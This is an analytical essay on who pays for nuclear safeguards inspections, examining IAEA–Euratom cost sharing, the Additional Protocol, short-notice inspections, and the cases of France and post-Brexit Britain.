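IAEA inspectors spent about 13,000 days in the field in 2021, excluding time in pandemic quarantine. Dividing the 2026 safeguards budget by that number gives about €13,000 a day. At that rate, 1,800 person-days would be worth about €23 million a year, or 14% of the budget.

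That estimate of the saving is far too high, because the €13,000 includes laboratories, data analysis, cameras and headquarters staff, most of which the IAEA still needs after it cancels a visit. If cancelling one person-day saved €2,000 in working time and travel, cancelling the 1,800 days would save €3.6 million. The €2,000 is a guess, but the true figure is probably much closer to it than to €13,000.

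Some of the partnership's new costs would also have to be subtracted from the total savings. In *IAEA safeguards in the 1990s*, Pellaud and Hooper name staff, equipment and travel as the main safeguards costs. The partnership reduced staff and travel costs partly by spending more on equipment.

Taking fewer samples may also have saved money. Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought the number could be halved, which would have roughly halved the cost of transport and analysis, but they do not report how many samples the inspectorates took afterwards.

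### Later savings from integrated safeguards

Inspection effort in Europe kept changing after 1995, for reasons that had little to do with the partnership. The most important was integrated safeguards, which the IAEA first applied to a state in 2001. This approach lets the IAEA make fewer routine inspections in a state if it can conclude, using its wider access under an Additional Protocol, that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use.

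The partnership produced savings because one inspector could do a job for two organisations, whereas integrated safeguards produce them because the IAEA decides it no longer needs some of the jobs at all. The IAEA can do this even in a country with no regional inspectorate.

At light-water reactors, integrated safeguards can extend the interval for checking spent fuel from three months to a year, which could end the three interim inspections. For 40 reactors with one-day visits by one inspector, that would save 120 person-days a year, minus any time spent on short-notice inspections that replaced them. If two inspectors had still been making each visit, the change would have saved 240 person-days, so the partnership had already saved half of that.

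Estimates of the worldwide effect vary. In 2004, two specialists put it at about 5% of all person-days, and about 20% at reactors and plants making low-enriched uranium fuel. A later estimate put it at several hundred days of inspection at light-water reactors. In the IAEA's yearly figures for 1980 to 2022, each additional state under integrated safeguards is associated with about 176 fewer person-days, after allowing for the number of facilities, the amount of nuclear material and other trends.

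The last figure needs care because it is a worldwide average from a statistical model, and many of the states concerned have so little nuclear material that the IAEA could never have saved 176 person-days there. The same model links more remote data transfer with more inspection, although remote transfer is meant to reduce inspection. The IAEA credited remote monitoring with saving about 277 person-days in 2010. Many of the factors in the regression grew over the same decades, which makes their effects hard to separate.

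The Additional Protocol also meant extra work at first, because the IAEA usually needs several years of closer scrutiny before it can draw the conclusion that allows it to inspect less. In the same yearly figures, Additional Protocols are associated with more person-days. For Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states, where the Protocol took effect in 2004, a comparison between 1991 and today would combine the effects of this extra work, the later reduction and the partnership. The 1995 figures are a better test of the partnership because they predate both the extra work and the reduction.

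### Which payers gain

Suppose an IAEA person-day costs c, a Euratom person-day costs e, and EU members pay a share s of the IAEA's budget. If the IAEA drops a duplicate day, EU members save s × c and the other members save (1 − s) × c. If the day was necessary and Euratom takes it over, both groups save the same amounts through the IAEA, but EU members also pay all of e through the EU budget.

The table shows the results if each day costs €1,000, s is 23%, and the IAEA passes any saving on to its members.

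| Change | EU payers | Other IAEA members | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IAEA drops a duplicate day | Save €230 | Save €770 | Save €1,000 |
| Euratom drops a duplicate day | Save €1,000 | No change | Save €1,000 |
| A necessary day moves from the IAEA to Euratom | Pay €770 more | Save €770 | No change |
| A necessary day moves from Euratom to the IAEA | Save €770 | Pay €770 more | No change |

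When two inspectors do a job that needs only one, removing either saves the same total amount. EU payers would save more than four times as much if Euratom's inspector left as they would if the IAEA's did, but governments outside the EU would save money only if the IAEA's inspector left. Thorstensen and Chitumbo measured success by the fall in IAEA person-days, a saving that mostly benefits countries outside the EU.

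A real agreement usually combines both kinds of change. EU payers break even if Euratom takes over a share s × c / e of the days the IAEA drops. With equal daily costs that share is 23%, so for every day Euratom takes over, the IAEA would have to drop more than three days that nobody replaces. If a Euratom day cost €800, the share would rise to 29%.

For the fall of 1,800 person-days, the rule gives a limit of 414. EU payers saved money if Euratom took on fewer extra days than that, and subsidised the other payers if it took on more. With an EU share of 21%, the limit would be 378. These figures are based on today's shares and equal daily costs, but the EU's share in the early 1990s would have been different because the EU had fewer members and there was more shielding. The 1,800 days also include days saved by the closures rather than by the partnership.

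EU payers probably gained, because so much of the old effort was observation or exceeded the IAEA's own criteria, but they gained much less than the headline figure. Even if Euratom took over none of the work, EU payers' share of the saving was less than a quarter.

### Where the saved days went

The calculation assumes that the IAEA returned the money, but the agency seems to have used the days it saved for other work. Thorstensen and Chitumbo write that the saving let the IAEA direct resources to, for example, the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union. When those states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA had more plants to inspect.

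The IAEA had few other ways to meet such demands. From 1985, its largest contributors pressed for "zero real growth", under which the budget could rise only with inflation. Pellaud and Hooper, who then ran the safeguards department and its planning division, thought it unrealistic to cut trained staff while the number of facilities and the amount of material kept growing. They suggested that savings on traditional inspections might pay for new measures to find undeclared nuclear activities.

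The practice has continued. The IAEA's programme and budget for 2026–27 lists €4.4 million in lasting efficiency savings, which the agency has "reinvested". The IAEA used 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026).

If the IAEA would otherwise have raised its charges to pay for the new inspections, members avoided an increase, and the shares in the table still apply. If it would instead have skipped them, nobody saved money, and the benefit was better coverage of the former Soviet states. EU payers financed 23% of that coverage, based on today's share.

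When Euratom takes over a necessary inspection day from the IAEA, the transfer looks worse for EU payers if the IAEA spends the freed day in Kazakhstan. They pay the full cost of Euratom's inspector and get no reduction in their IAEA contributions, so the EU has in effect given the IAEA one day of inspection.

European institutions had reasons to accept this. The Commission's paper on regional safeguards systems had criticised how much the IAEA spent in places where diversion was unlikely, and moving inspectors from Western Europe to the former Soviet Union was a step towards changing that. In June 2026 the European Union still strongly supported the IAEA's efforts to become more efficient. This does not show that every finance ministry was content to pay for Euratom as well, since a government can welcome fewer IAEA visits but dislike the cost of replacing them.

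In May 2026 the EU expressed "strong concern" that IAEA members still owed €124.2 million in regular budget contributions, equal to nearly a third of the 2025 assessment. The Korea Times column blames the United States and China for much of the problem. It reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, warned in June that the agency would not be able to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon.

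Late payment also changes who is financing inspections at a given time. If a third of one year's contributions were still unpaid but every EU member had paid in full, the EU's 23% share of the bill would make up about 35% of the cash the IAEA had received.

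## Disputes over short-notice and state-level inspections

The savings of the 1990s came from using fewer people to check declared nuclear material. On 30 April 2004 the Additional Protocol took effect in the 15 countries that then made up the EU, and the IAEA began to look there for undeclared material and activities. Euratom has only a small part in that search. Member states hold much of the information needed for it, and the IAEA wants to visit some plants at such short notice that Euratom's inspectors cannot easily get there in time.

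### Who reports what under the Additional Protocol

The 1973 agreement already allowed the IAEA to follow up suspicions with special inspections. But Mildenstein, in her article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, writes that member states vehemently resisted such a broad power, so the IAEA has rarely used it. She gives this as one reason safeguards were weak at finding undeclared activity, and cites Iraq's secret weapons programme as an example of the danger. *EU confirms commitment to the strengthening of nuclear safeguards*, a notice from CORDIS, the Commission's research news service, records the start of talks on three additional protocols for EU states. One now covers the states without nuclear weapons, and France and Britain each negotiated their own.

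Much of what the IAEA now asks for never appeared in Euratom's accounts. A workshop that makes parts for enrichment centrifuges may not hold a gram of uranium, so Euratom has no reason to know about it. The Additional Protocol for the non-nuclear-weapon states therefore divides the reporting three ways:

| Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|
| Member state | Fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material; operations at nuclear plants and other places that use nuclear material; the scale of listed activities, such as making centrifuge parts; trade in listed equipment; plans for the next ten years |
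| Euratom | Uranium mines and plants that concentrate uranium or thorium; large stocks of material not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment; material exempted from safeguards |
| Both | Every building on a nuclear site, with a map; certain radioactive waste that is no longer under safeguards; answers to the IAEA's follow-up questions |

The IAEA can check these reports through "complementary access", which lets its inspectors visit places beyond the agreed strategic points and take environmental samples. The IAEA gives 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours in some cases. Mildenstein calls the Community a mere "information broker" in this area. Member states now also have seats on the Liaison Committee, since Euratom can't speak for them on matters outside its powers.

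The law is unsettled on whether Euratom could conduct such a search itself. Mildenstein sees strong arguments for it in the Euratom Treaty, which gives inspectors wide access and requires the Community to make certain that nobody diverts material. But she finds it equally plausible that the treaty was never intended as a classic non-proliferation instrument. If so, the IAEA has no partner to share the cost of this work.

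Some governments have handed part of their own reporting to the Commission through "side-letters". Of the 13 non-nuclear-weapon states in the EU when the Additional Protocol took effect, all but Austria, Finland and Sweden had signed them. This account comes from K. Murakami, then a director in the IAEA's safeguards department, and four colleagues, in the IAEA's *Addressing Verification Challenges* (2007), the proceedings of an October 2006 symposium.

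The choice partly reflects how each country organises its own controls. EU law does not require a national safeguards authority. Södersten (2019), in *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU*, compared four countries and found that Finland and Sweden had kept their national authorities, while Germany and Spain, which are also among the side-letter states, had no separate authority. Södersten attributes the difference to tradition, timing and geopolitics, and warns that, as a result, plant operators in different countries may not compete on equal terms.

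The side-letters probably also shift some costs from states to the EU budget. Under the 1973 agreement each party pays for its own responsibilities, and lawyers read the Additional Protocol and that agreement as one document. If Spain delegates a report to the Commission, the EU budget presumably pays for the staff who prepare it. Swedish taxpayers then help pay for Spain's report as well as for their own national authority. The amounts may be small, because the side-letters cover only certain provisions, and neither Mildenstein nor Murakami and his colleagues give a figure.

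The EU states under the 1973 agreement and the Commission sent their first declarations in October 2004, and the IAEA replied with more than 350 requests for clarification. By the end of 2005, Commission inspectors had attended 45 complementary access visits in the EU. Murakami and colleagues report no major difficulties with the inspectors' presence, though the parties still had to settle the use of photography and some inconsistent results from environmental samples. The Commission was in effect paying its own staff to attend these visits, though on Mildenstein's reading it has no active role in them.

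### The Commission's plan to inspect less

While the IAEA was taking on this extra work, the Commission was preparing to do less traditional inspection. Ten more countries were about to join the EU, and the European Parliament (2002) had called for more resources so that Euratom could inspect more plants to the same standard. The Commission instead looked for ways to inspect more selectively.

*Status of the implementation of Euratom Treaty Safeguards and related R&D* (Boella, 2006), by a head of unit in the Commission's safeguards directorate, describes the sequence of events. A high-level expert group reported in 2002 and a scientific advisory group in 2003. The energy commissioner presented new approaches to fellow commissioners in 2004. National experts discussed the subject in London in October 2005, and in December the committee of member states' ambassadors in Brussels "noted" an informal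 paper called "New Framework for Euratom Safeguards". In April 2006 the Commission sent governments a draft on how it would apply the treaty.

Under the draft, inspectors would mainly audit how well operators kept their own accounts, and would make fewer physical checks, at selected places. At a fuel plant, for example, they might examine how staff calibrate the scales and correct mistakes, instead of weighing the drums themselves as they had before. The amount of checking would depend on the material, the plant's complexity and safeguards equipment, and the quality of the operator's accounting.

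There is a reasonable case for using audits, since a good one can reveal a fault that affects every measurement but that a random sample of drums may miss. Andris Piebalgs, then the energy commissioner, told the 2006 symposium that after nearly 50 years of inspections it was natural for the Commission to adapt its practices from time to time. The Euratom Treaty requires the Commission to satisfy itself that material is not diverted, but leaves it considerable freedom in how to do so.

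The IAEA had come to depend on Euratom's measurements. Suppose the two bodies share six measuring tasks at a plant and each performs three. If Euratom replaces its three with an audit, the IAEA must either perform all six or accept weaker evidence. When work moves to the IAEA, most of its cost shifts from EU taxpayers to governments elsewhere. Under Article 13 of the 1973 Protocol, a cut in Euratom's agreed effort would also release the IAEA from its own agreed maximum, so operators might see little benefit.

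The plan's effects appeared before anyone had agreed to it. According to Murakami and colleagues, the Commission provided fewer inspection resources during 2004 and 2005 and noticeably less support for maintaining and replacing shared equipment, especially surveillance systems. If a neglected camera fails between visits, inspectors may have to remeasure everything it was meant to monitor, which can cost more than repairing the camera.

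In May 2005 Piebalgs met Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, and the Commission restored its support. It still intended to negotiate a new arrangement, but promised to attend every IAEA inspection in the meantime. Murakami and his colleagues wrote that the IAEA could not go back to the situation before 1992. They wanted the Commission to introduce its new framework gradually, and only after an agreement that dealt fully with the operational and financial consequences.

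Murakami and his colleagues also described the New Partnership Approach as legally binding, and said that any replacement would need the approval of all parties to the safeguards agreement. Mildenstein treats the partnership papers as working documents that rank below the legally binding attachments for each plant. The two claims concern slightly different texts, the agreement signed in 1992 and the papers that apply it, but the disagreement affects how freely either side can withdraw. If Murakami and his colleagues were right, the Commission couldn't reduce its share of the work without the governments' consent. On Mildenstein's view, officials can change the papers as they did before, within the limits of the 1973 agreement.

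It is less clear what the governments thought of the plan. Boella records no objections and no endorsement. Officials say a committee has "noted" a paper when it has received it without approving it, so the ambassadors' decision is little evidence of whether their governments welcomed cheaper inspections or worried that inspections would be weaker.

Relations improved over the following months. The European Commission (2007) reported that the high level of the Liaison Committee met in Vienna on 18 January 2007 and agreed to strengthen cooperation "on the basis of their respective roles". The committee is supposed to meet at least once a year, but Agence Europe's headline, *Commission and IAEA reactivate Liaison Committee to establish nuclear safeguards* (2007), suggests that its senior meetings had lapsed during the dispute.

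The partnership survived these disputes, with some changes. In January 2010 the two bodies announced arrangements for integrated safeguards in all the EU's non-nuclear-weapon states with significant nuclear activities, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union* (2010). Commission officials reported in *Implementation of Euratom Safeguards* that the inspectorates had revised their partnership papers for the main types of plant. The Commission was also introducing a formal quality-management system for its inspectorate, partly to give the IAEA more confidence in its results.

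### What short notice costs Euratom

Integrated safeguards allow fewer routine visits, but some of those that remain are harder to plan. An operator who expects inspectors in March, June and September knows roughly how long it has between visits to conceal something. If the IAEA chooses the dates and plants at random, an inspection could happen on any day, so fewer visits can deter the same diversion. Olli Heinonen, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, said in UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog and European Union reach accord on safeguards* (2010) that the new approach reduced both the burden on states and the IAEA's inspection effort, but he did not mention Euratom's effort.

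Short-notice inspections work best when the operator has already committed to its figures. Murakami and colleagues describe a "mailbox" to which operators submit accounting data. If a fuel plant reports on Monday that it has finished 20 assemblies, and the IAEA announces on Tuesday that it will inspect on Wednesday, the operator can't change Monday's entry to match what is in the plant.

The IAEA tells Euratom about these short-notice random inspections only 24 to 48 hours ahead. Mildenstein says that Euratom has to take part, which is difficult at such notice, so it keeps inspectors on stand-by. Neither she nor the IAEA's officials give a cost for this. The usual unit, the person-day of inspection, counts only time with access to a plant, so it leaves out days that inspectors spend on stand-by in Luxembourg.

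The cost depends mainly on how much other work inspectors lose while waiting. In the earlier example, 40 reactors each have three one-day interim inspections a year, which the two bodies share equally at 60 working days each. If 40 random inspections replace those 120 visits, with one inspector from each body at every one, and Euratom keeps two people ready on each of 250 working days, inspections use 40 of its 500 stand-by days. The table shows the result for different amounts of work lost on the other 460.

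| Working time lost while waiting | IAEA, days a year | Euratom, days a year | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old arrangement, no stand-by | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| None | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 10% | 40 | 86 | 126 |
| 25% | 40 | 155 | 195 |
| 50% | 40 | 270 | 310 |

In this example the IAEA always saves 20 days. Euratom is worse off once its inspectors lose more than about 4% of their time to waiting, and the two bodies together are worse off above about 9%. The inputs are invented. The real loss could be low if inspectors can review data at their desks while they wait, but it would be higher if being on call kept them from longer inspections abroad. The number of stand-by days depends on how much of the year Euratom has to cover, and hardly at all on how often the IAEA calls.

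The IAEA chooses the notice period, but Euratom pays to keep inspectors on a permanent standby rota. Euratom is unlikely to recover the money under the 1973 agreement's rule on extraordinary expenses, because a permanent rota is hard to attribute to a specific IAEA request.

Mildenstein notes that the stand-by system works only if the IAEA supplies additional information. If Euratom knew which weeks to cover, it could halve its rota. But the more people know the schedule, the more likely an operator is to learn it. The IAEA also plans its shared equipment on the assumption that Euratom might cheat, which gives it a similar reason to keep its inspection dates secret. It could reduce the risk by telling only a few Euratom planners which weeks to staff, without naming the plants.

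Mildenstein writes that the IAEA's legal right to make short-notice and unannounced inspections is still debated. The 1973 agreement clearly anticipates unannounced visits, because Article 84 requires the IAEA to minimise the practical difficulties they cause for operators, the state and the Community. This leaves open whether a visit that Euratom can't reach in time is a practical difficulty the IAEA should have avoided. Murakami and his colleagues considered short-notice inspections and complementary access essential to the new system, and wanted "exceptional flexibility" from the Commission, operators and state authorities.

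### Whether the IAEA may inspect alone

Euratom would not need to keep inspectors on stand-by if an IAEA inspector could do the job alone, which the "one job, one person" principle seems to allow. Euratom would also save the day an inspector spends attending, and the IAEA could arrive without coordinating with anyone.

Article 14 of the Protocol, under which the IAEA inspects at the same time as Euratom, is an obstacle to short-notice and state-level inspections. Mildenstein accepts that the partnership can change how the two bodies carry out the 1973 agreement, but argues that any further development must stay within that agreement. Her objection is stronger for routine inspections than for complementary access, which rests on the Additional Protocol and largely concerns matters outside Euratom's mandate.

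The IAEA's argument is about independence. Murakami and his colleagues asked for "direct and parallel communication" with plant operators and state representatives. Under the old joint-team rules, requests had normally gone through the Euratom inspector. If the IAEA needs another body to arrange its access, that body can delay inspections, even unintentionally. A government outside Europe might then reasonably question whether an inspection was a surprise.

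The Commission seems to want its inspectors present so that it can keep control of inspections on what is legally Community territory and avoid a precedent for the IAEA dealing directly with operators. Cost does not explain its caution very well, since it would save money by letting the IAEA go alone. The Commission also has a practical reason to attend, because it may have to act on a discrepancy found by an IAEA inspector and will have a better case if its own inspector saw the evidence.

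The IAEA has wanted Euratom's continued help as well as more independence from it. In a 2006 paper, IAEA officials complained that Euratom was contributing fewer people and less equipment, and asked for more freedom to approach operators directly. Both wishes could be met, but Euratom would then bear much of the expense while having less control.

One compromise would be to give Euratom a right, but not a duty, to attend short-notice inspections. It could then send an inspector when one was nearby and otherwise rely on recorded data. Mildenstein asks whether Article 14 permits this. An amendment or an agreed interpretation would remove the doubt, and the parties have amended the Protocol before, to give member states seats on the Liaison Committee.

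### Planning by state in a supranational system

The IAEA used to plan inspections mainly plant by plant. Under its state-level approach, it plans for each country as a whole, considering the country's nuclear industry and the quality of its state or regional accounting system. A country with one reactor and no means of enriching uranium or separating plutonium has fewer routes to a weapon than a country with the full set of plants, so the IAEA can focus on different things in each.

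In the EU, the IAEA first applied state-level plans in new member states, starting with Hungary in December 2004, Slovenia in November 2005 and Poland early in 2006. All three had their own safeguards agreements with the IAEA at the time, so it could deal with each government directly. Murakami and colleagues thought these countries could serve as models for the rest of the EU. The Commission could reply that they were poor models, because no supranational inspectorate was involved when those agreements were made.

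The legal question is who speaks for a member state. Governments have transferred their safeguards powers over nuclear material to the Community, so a German ministry cannot negotiate with the IAEA over how often inspectors count fuel at a German plant. Yet the same ministry is responsible for much of the information about research and exports, which the state plan uses alongside information about nuclear material. Mildenstein adds that these plans are internal IAEA documents with no legal force, unlike the attachments that the two bodies negotiate for each plant. The IAEA could therefore decide in a state plan to inspect differently, and the Commission would see the effect only when the two arranged visits. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2018* (2018) lists close consultation with the state "and/or regional authority" as a condition for such plans, which may reduce the problem but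 does not establish who makes the final decision.

Different inspection plans for different countries can also undo some of the savings from sharing. Suppose two member states have identical fuel plants, and each plant receives four one-day interim visits a year. Both inspectorates need all eight visits, and one inspector makes each visit for both, so each inspectorate supplies four inspector-days. The IAEA then decides it needs only two visits in the first country but five in the second. Euratom has no reason under its treaty to treat the countries differently, so it still needs four visits in each.

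| | Visits both need | Visits only Euratom needs | Visits only the IAEA needs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan for both countries | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Separate plans: first country | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Separate plans: second country | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The IAEA now needs seven visits instead of eight, but the total number of visits has risen from eight to nine. If the two bodies split the six shared visits equally, the IAEA still supplies four inspector-days and Euratom supplies five. Euratom could reduce the total by adjusting its visits to the IAEA's plan, but it would then be inspecting identical plants unequally because of another organisation's mandate.

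Equal treatment matters to both sides. Mildenstein says the IAEA may use only the measures in the relevant legal agreements, which keeps the system non-discriminatory among states with the same agreements. She still wants the Commission to check that differences between member states are properly justified. Operators compete across borders, so the cost of an extra stoppage in one country puts its operator at a disadvantage to rivals elsewhere.

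As a remedy, Commission officials proposed in *Implementation of Euratom Safeguards* (2013) that the IAEA develop a "regional level concept" to complement its state plans, or at least include factors specific to a region. This makes some sense because Europe's nuclear industry crosses borders. The 1973 agreement already exempts transfers within the Community from the ad hoc inspections that the IAEA may make when material enters or leaves a country. A plan for Germany alone may take too little account of what a German company could do with material or a plant in the Netherlands, though the IAEA does receive information about transfers between member states.

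The IAEA can't adopt a single regional plan because each government made its own commitment under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA has to reach a conclusion about each. A favourable finding for the EU as a whole would be little use if one member had a secret nuclear programme. Regional factors could inform the individual plans without replacing them, which is roughly Mildenstein's conclusion. She considers the New Partnership Approach compatible with state-level planning, because the partnership organises inspections at plants while state-level plans cover the country as a whole. But she expects that Euratom and the IAEA will have to revise some of their partnership documents.

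### The warning of 10 June 2021

The IAEA's wider searches and the Euratom inspectorate can support each other, as the case mentioned earlier shows. IAEA inspectors who were at a site for complementary access found nuclear material that the operator had written off, and the Commission issued its warning on 10 June 2021.

Mildenstein blames the operator's accounting system, which had lost track of the material. She argues that this was not a diversion, and nobody appears to have taken the material for another purpose. The Commission published the warning that October, but the details of the case remain unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how often Euratom had inspected the site before.

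More of the usual measurements would probably not have found the material, because inspectors choose their samples from the operator's list and the material was no longer on it. If a store has 100 listed drums and one that the operator has written off, two inspectors can each measure all 100 correctly and learn nothing about the written-off drum. The IAEA's visit helped because its inspectors set out to check whether the site held anything missing from the accounts.

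Euratom's inspectors had the legal power to look for the material themselves, but they routinely checked declarations instead. The case is also relevant to the Commission's 2006 plan, in which auditors were meant to look for unreliable accounting systems. A thorough audit might have caught the operator writing off material without checking where it had gone, but in a weaker one the auditors might have accepted the accounts because the entries were complete.

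The Commission could address the operator directly, and it issued a warning, the mildest sanction available to it. This was proportionate to the fault, since the material was badly stored but nobody seems to have meant to hide it. A report to the Security Council would have been a strange response.

A single case can't establish how often this happens, and Mildenstein, who uses it to show that the two systems complement each other, works for one of them. But it does suggest that overlap is worth paying for when the two bodies ask different questions at the same site, because they can find things that neither would find alone, whereas a second reading from the same detector mainly guards against mistakes in the first. Under the rule that each side pays for its own responsibilities, the IAEA would have paid for the visit and the Commission for the legal procedure that followed.

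## Three other divisions of cost: France, Britain, and Argentina with Brazil

In Germany or Spain, Euratom and the IAEA both have to reach a finding on all civil nuclear material, so their costs depend on how they share the work. France has nuclear weapons, and the IAEA has no duty to inspect all French civil plants, so most of the cost falls on Euratom. Britain had a similar arrangement until it left Euratom and had to build a replacement. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint inspectorate that only their two governments pay for.

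### France: Euratom does most of the work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards, but all five have signed voluntary agreements. Each state lists the civil installations it is willing to open, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. France's agreement, to which Euratom is also a party, took effect in 1981.

Euratom cannot select in this way. Article 84 of its treaty forbids discrimination based on the material's intended use, so the Commission has the same duty at a civil fuel plant in France as at one in Germany.

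The IAEA has good reasons to select few French plants. An inspection in Germany helps show that the country is keeping its promise not to make a bomb, a promise France never made. Inspecting an advanced French plant can give the IAEA experience, and it answers the complaint that only countries without nuclear weapons have to accept inspectors. But it also takes person-days that the IAEA could spend in countries where a diversion would break the treaty.

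Suppose ten identical plants each need 60 person-days of inspection a year, and the two bodies split the work equally wherever both inspect. If a day costs the same for each body and EU members pay 23% of the IAEA's budget, the results are:

| Where the plants are | Euratom, person-days | IAEA, person-days | Share of total cost that EU payers bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| State without nuclear weapons; both bodies inspect all ten | 300 | 300 | 62% |
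| France; the IAEA selects two | 540 | 60 | 92% |

These inputs are invented, but the actual pattern is probably similar. Many of the 450 or so inspections that Euratom made alone in 2016 were presumably in France and Britain. *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018), an impact assessment by BEIS, then the British energy ministry, uses Euratom data for 2014 to put Britain's share of Euratom's inspection person-days at about 26%. France has a larger civil nuclear industry, so its share may well have been as high.

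Euratom's work in France and Britain has led to sanctions against operators. Of the sanctions that Mildenstein lists in her article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, four concerned British operators and one concerned a plant at Cadarache in France. The IAEA could not have been relied on to find the faults behind these sanctions, because it might not have selected the sites for inspection.

### Britain inside Euratom

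According to *BREXATOM* (Sudakovova, 2019), Euratom inspected all of Britain's civil nuclear sites from 1973. In 1978 Britain became the first nuclear-weapon state with a voluntary agreement in force, and Euratom was a party to that agreement too.

Under the agreement, Britain listed the sites it offered, and the IAEA listed those it had chosen from them. The European Commission described both lists in 1979 as unilateral acts, so neither side had to negotiate its list with the other. The IAEA's choice had a large effect on its workload. Leaving the reprocessing plant in the 1979 examples off its list would have saved the IAEA 630 person-days a year, while Euratom's duty there would have stayed the same.

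Euratom also did Britain's central accounting for nuclear material. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections* (2018) describes automated checks that compared each declared shipment within the EU with the corresponding declared receipt. A country that left Euratom would therefore lose its accounting system as well as its inspectors.

Britain paid for about half of the Euratom inspection work it received. BEIS estimated that Euratom safeguards cost about £31 million a year across the EU. Britain received 26% of the inspection work, worth about £8.1 million, but supplied only about 12.8% of the EU budget, so it paid about £4 million of the safeguards bill. Other EU members covered the remaining £4.1 million.

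### What Britain had to build

Britain could have chosen a cheaper system that met only its obligations to the IAEA. The government rejected this option because it wanted to match Euratom's coverage and protect Britain's reputation. Britain needed some system because foreign suppliers require safeguards on the material they sell.

The job went to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already regulated nuclear safety and security. It expected to need 30 to 35 staff, including inspectors, accountants and reporting specialists, and a new computer system to process operators' reports and send data to the IAEA.

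BEIS put ONR's transition costs at about £28 million between April 2017 and December 2020. That figure overstates the cost of setting up the system. About £10 million fell in the first two years, mostly for recruitment, training, the computer system and help to the ministry. The other £17.5 million covered 21 months in which ONR would employ its new staff and run its system while Euratom was still responsible for inspections. Running the system for 21 months at the later rate of £9.5 million a year would cost £16.6 million, so most of the £17.5 million paid for two systems to run side by side. During the overlap, ONR's recruits could learn by shadowing Euratom's inspectors.

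Equipment was a smaller cost. BEIS allowed about £0.9 million for new equipment to support reporting to the IAEA and IAEA inspections. Euratom also had its own equipment at British sites. Sudakovova reports that under the draft withdrawal agreement of November 2018, Britain would take ownership of this equipment at the end of the transition period and reimburse the EU for it.

BEIS's yearly estimates, in 2017 prices, were:

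| Item | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Euratom's spending on safeguards in Britain | £8.1 million | None given |
| Britain's contribution to Euratom safeguards | £4.0 million | £3.3–4.9 million |
| ONR's cost of running the replacement | £9.5 million | £8.6–10.5 million |
| Operating costs of IAEA inspections in Britain | £0.9 million | None given |

The last row is surprising because the IAEA normally pays for its own inspections. BEIS wrote that the Euratom budget had covered this expense and that, based on early negotiations with the IAEA, Britain would have to take it over.

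### How much of the extra cost came from working alone

Excluding the IAEA item, Britain expected to pay £5.5 million a year more than it had paid through Euratom. About £4.1 million of this was the subsidy it lost from other members. The other £1.4 million came from ONR's higher running costs, though that difference could be between £0.5 million and £2.4 million, based on ONR's range of estimates.

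The £1.4 million reflects two opposing effects. Euratom could spread its management costs over many more inspections, but ONR could put its safeguards staff in existing offices and use support services it already had for safety and security. A country without such a regulator would probably have paid more.

Even £1.4 million may understate what Europe as a whole lost when the two systems separated. BEIS assigned Euratom's costs to Britain in proportion to inspection days, including a share of fixed costs such as computer systems and management. Those costs do not disappear when one member leaves. The table shows how the result depends on how much Euratom could actually cut its spending:

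| Fall in Euratom's yearly spending | Remaining members | Britain | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| £8.1 million | Save £4.1 million | Pays £5.5 million more | Pay £1.4 million more |
| £6 million | Save £2 million | Pays £5.5 million more | Pay £3.5 million more |
| £4 million | No change | Pays £5.5 million more | Pay £5.5 million more |

BEIS expected most of Euratom's costs to vary with inspection work, which makes the last row unlikely. The first row is probably too optimistic, so the true loss is likely somewhat above £1.4 million a year. In any case, the remaining members may have gained from Britain's departure, since its inspections cost twice what it contributed.

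All of this assumes that ONR would inspect as much as Euratom had, but it seems to inspect much less. ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* records 20 on-site inspections that year. If Britain's share of Euratom's visits in 2016 matched its share of person-days in 2014, Euratom made about 300 visits to British sites in 2016. The comparison is rough, because one ONR inspection may be equivalent to more than one Euratom visit, and Britain has since stopped reprocessing spent fuel. But a fall of this size suggests a change of method.

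ONR relies more on auditing. Each operator of a larger plant must write a plan to account for and control its material, and ONR checks whether the plan is adequate and whether the operator follows it. Some inspections test a whole system, such as the operator's measurements or data processing. This approach resembles the Commission's 2006 proposal, but the IAEA has less reason to worry about it in Britain, because the IAEA chooses where to inspect there and can take its own measurements.

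In 2025 the IAEA made 31 inspections in Britain, more than ONR did, although it visited only four facilities on two sites. For those inspections, ONR mainly prepared the site with the operator and accompanied the inspectors where necessary. ONR also processes reports from 67 material balance areas and regulates more than 130 small holders of nuclear material, such as universities. The inspection counts therefore leave out much of what ONR's safeguards staff do.

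The British case is thus better evidence about subsidies than about efficiency. It shows that a country with many nuclear plants can lose a large transfer when it leaves a shared inspectorate. But it is not a reliable comparison of what the same inspections cost under each system, because the cost figures are forecasts and ONR does not appear to have copied Euratom's inspections.

### Who pays in Britain now

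The government paid for the new system for its first 15 months. Since 1 April 2022, ONR has charged operators for most of its safeguards work, as it already did for safety and security. ONR's *Government response* (2021) notes that, after hearing from the industry, ministers agreed to keep funding some activities.

ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) shows income of £7.4 million under the label "EURATOM" in 2021–22 and nothing under that label since. This was probably the government's payment for safeguards, because it stopped when charges to industry began. If so, the system cost less in its first full financial year than the £8.6 million at the bottom of BEIS's range, even before adjusting for inflation. ONR does not divide its later costs by type of regulation, so it is hard to tell whether safeguards costs stayed that low.

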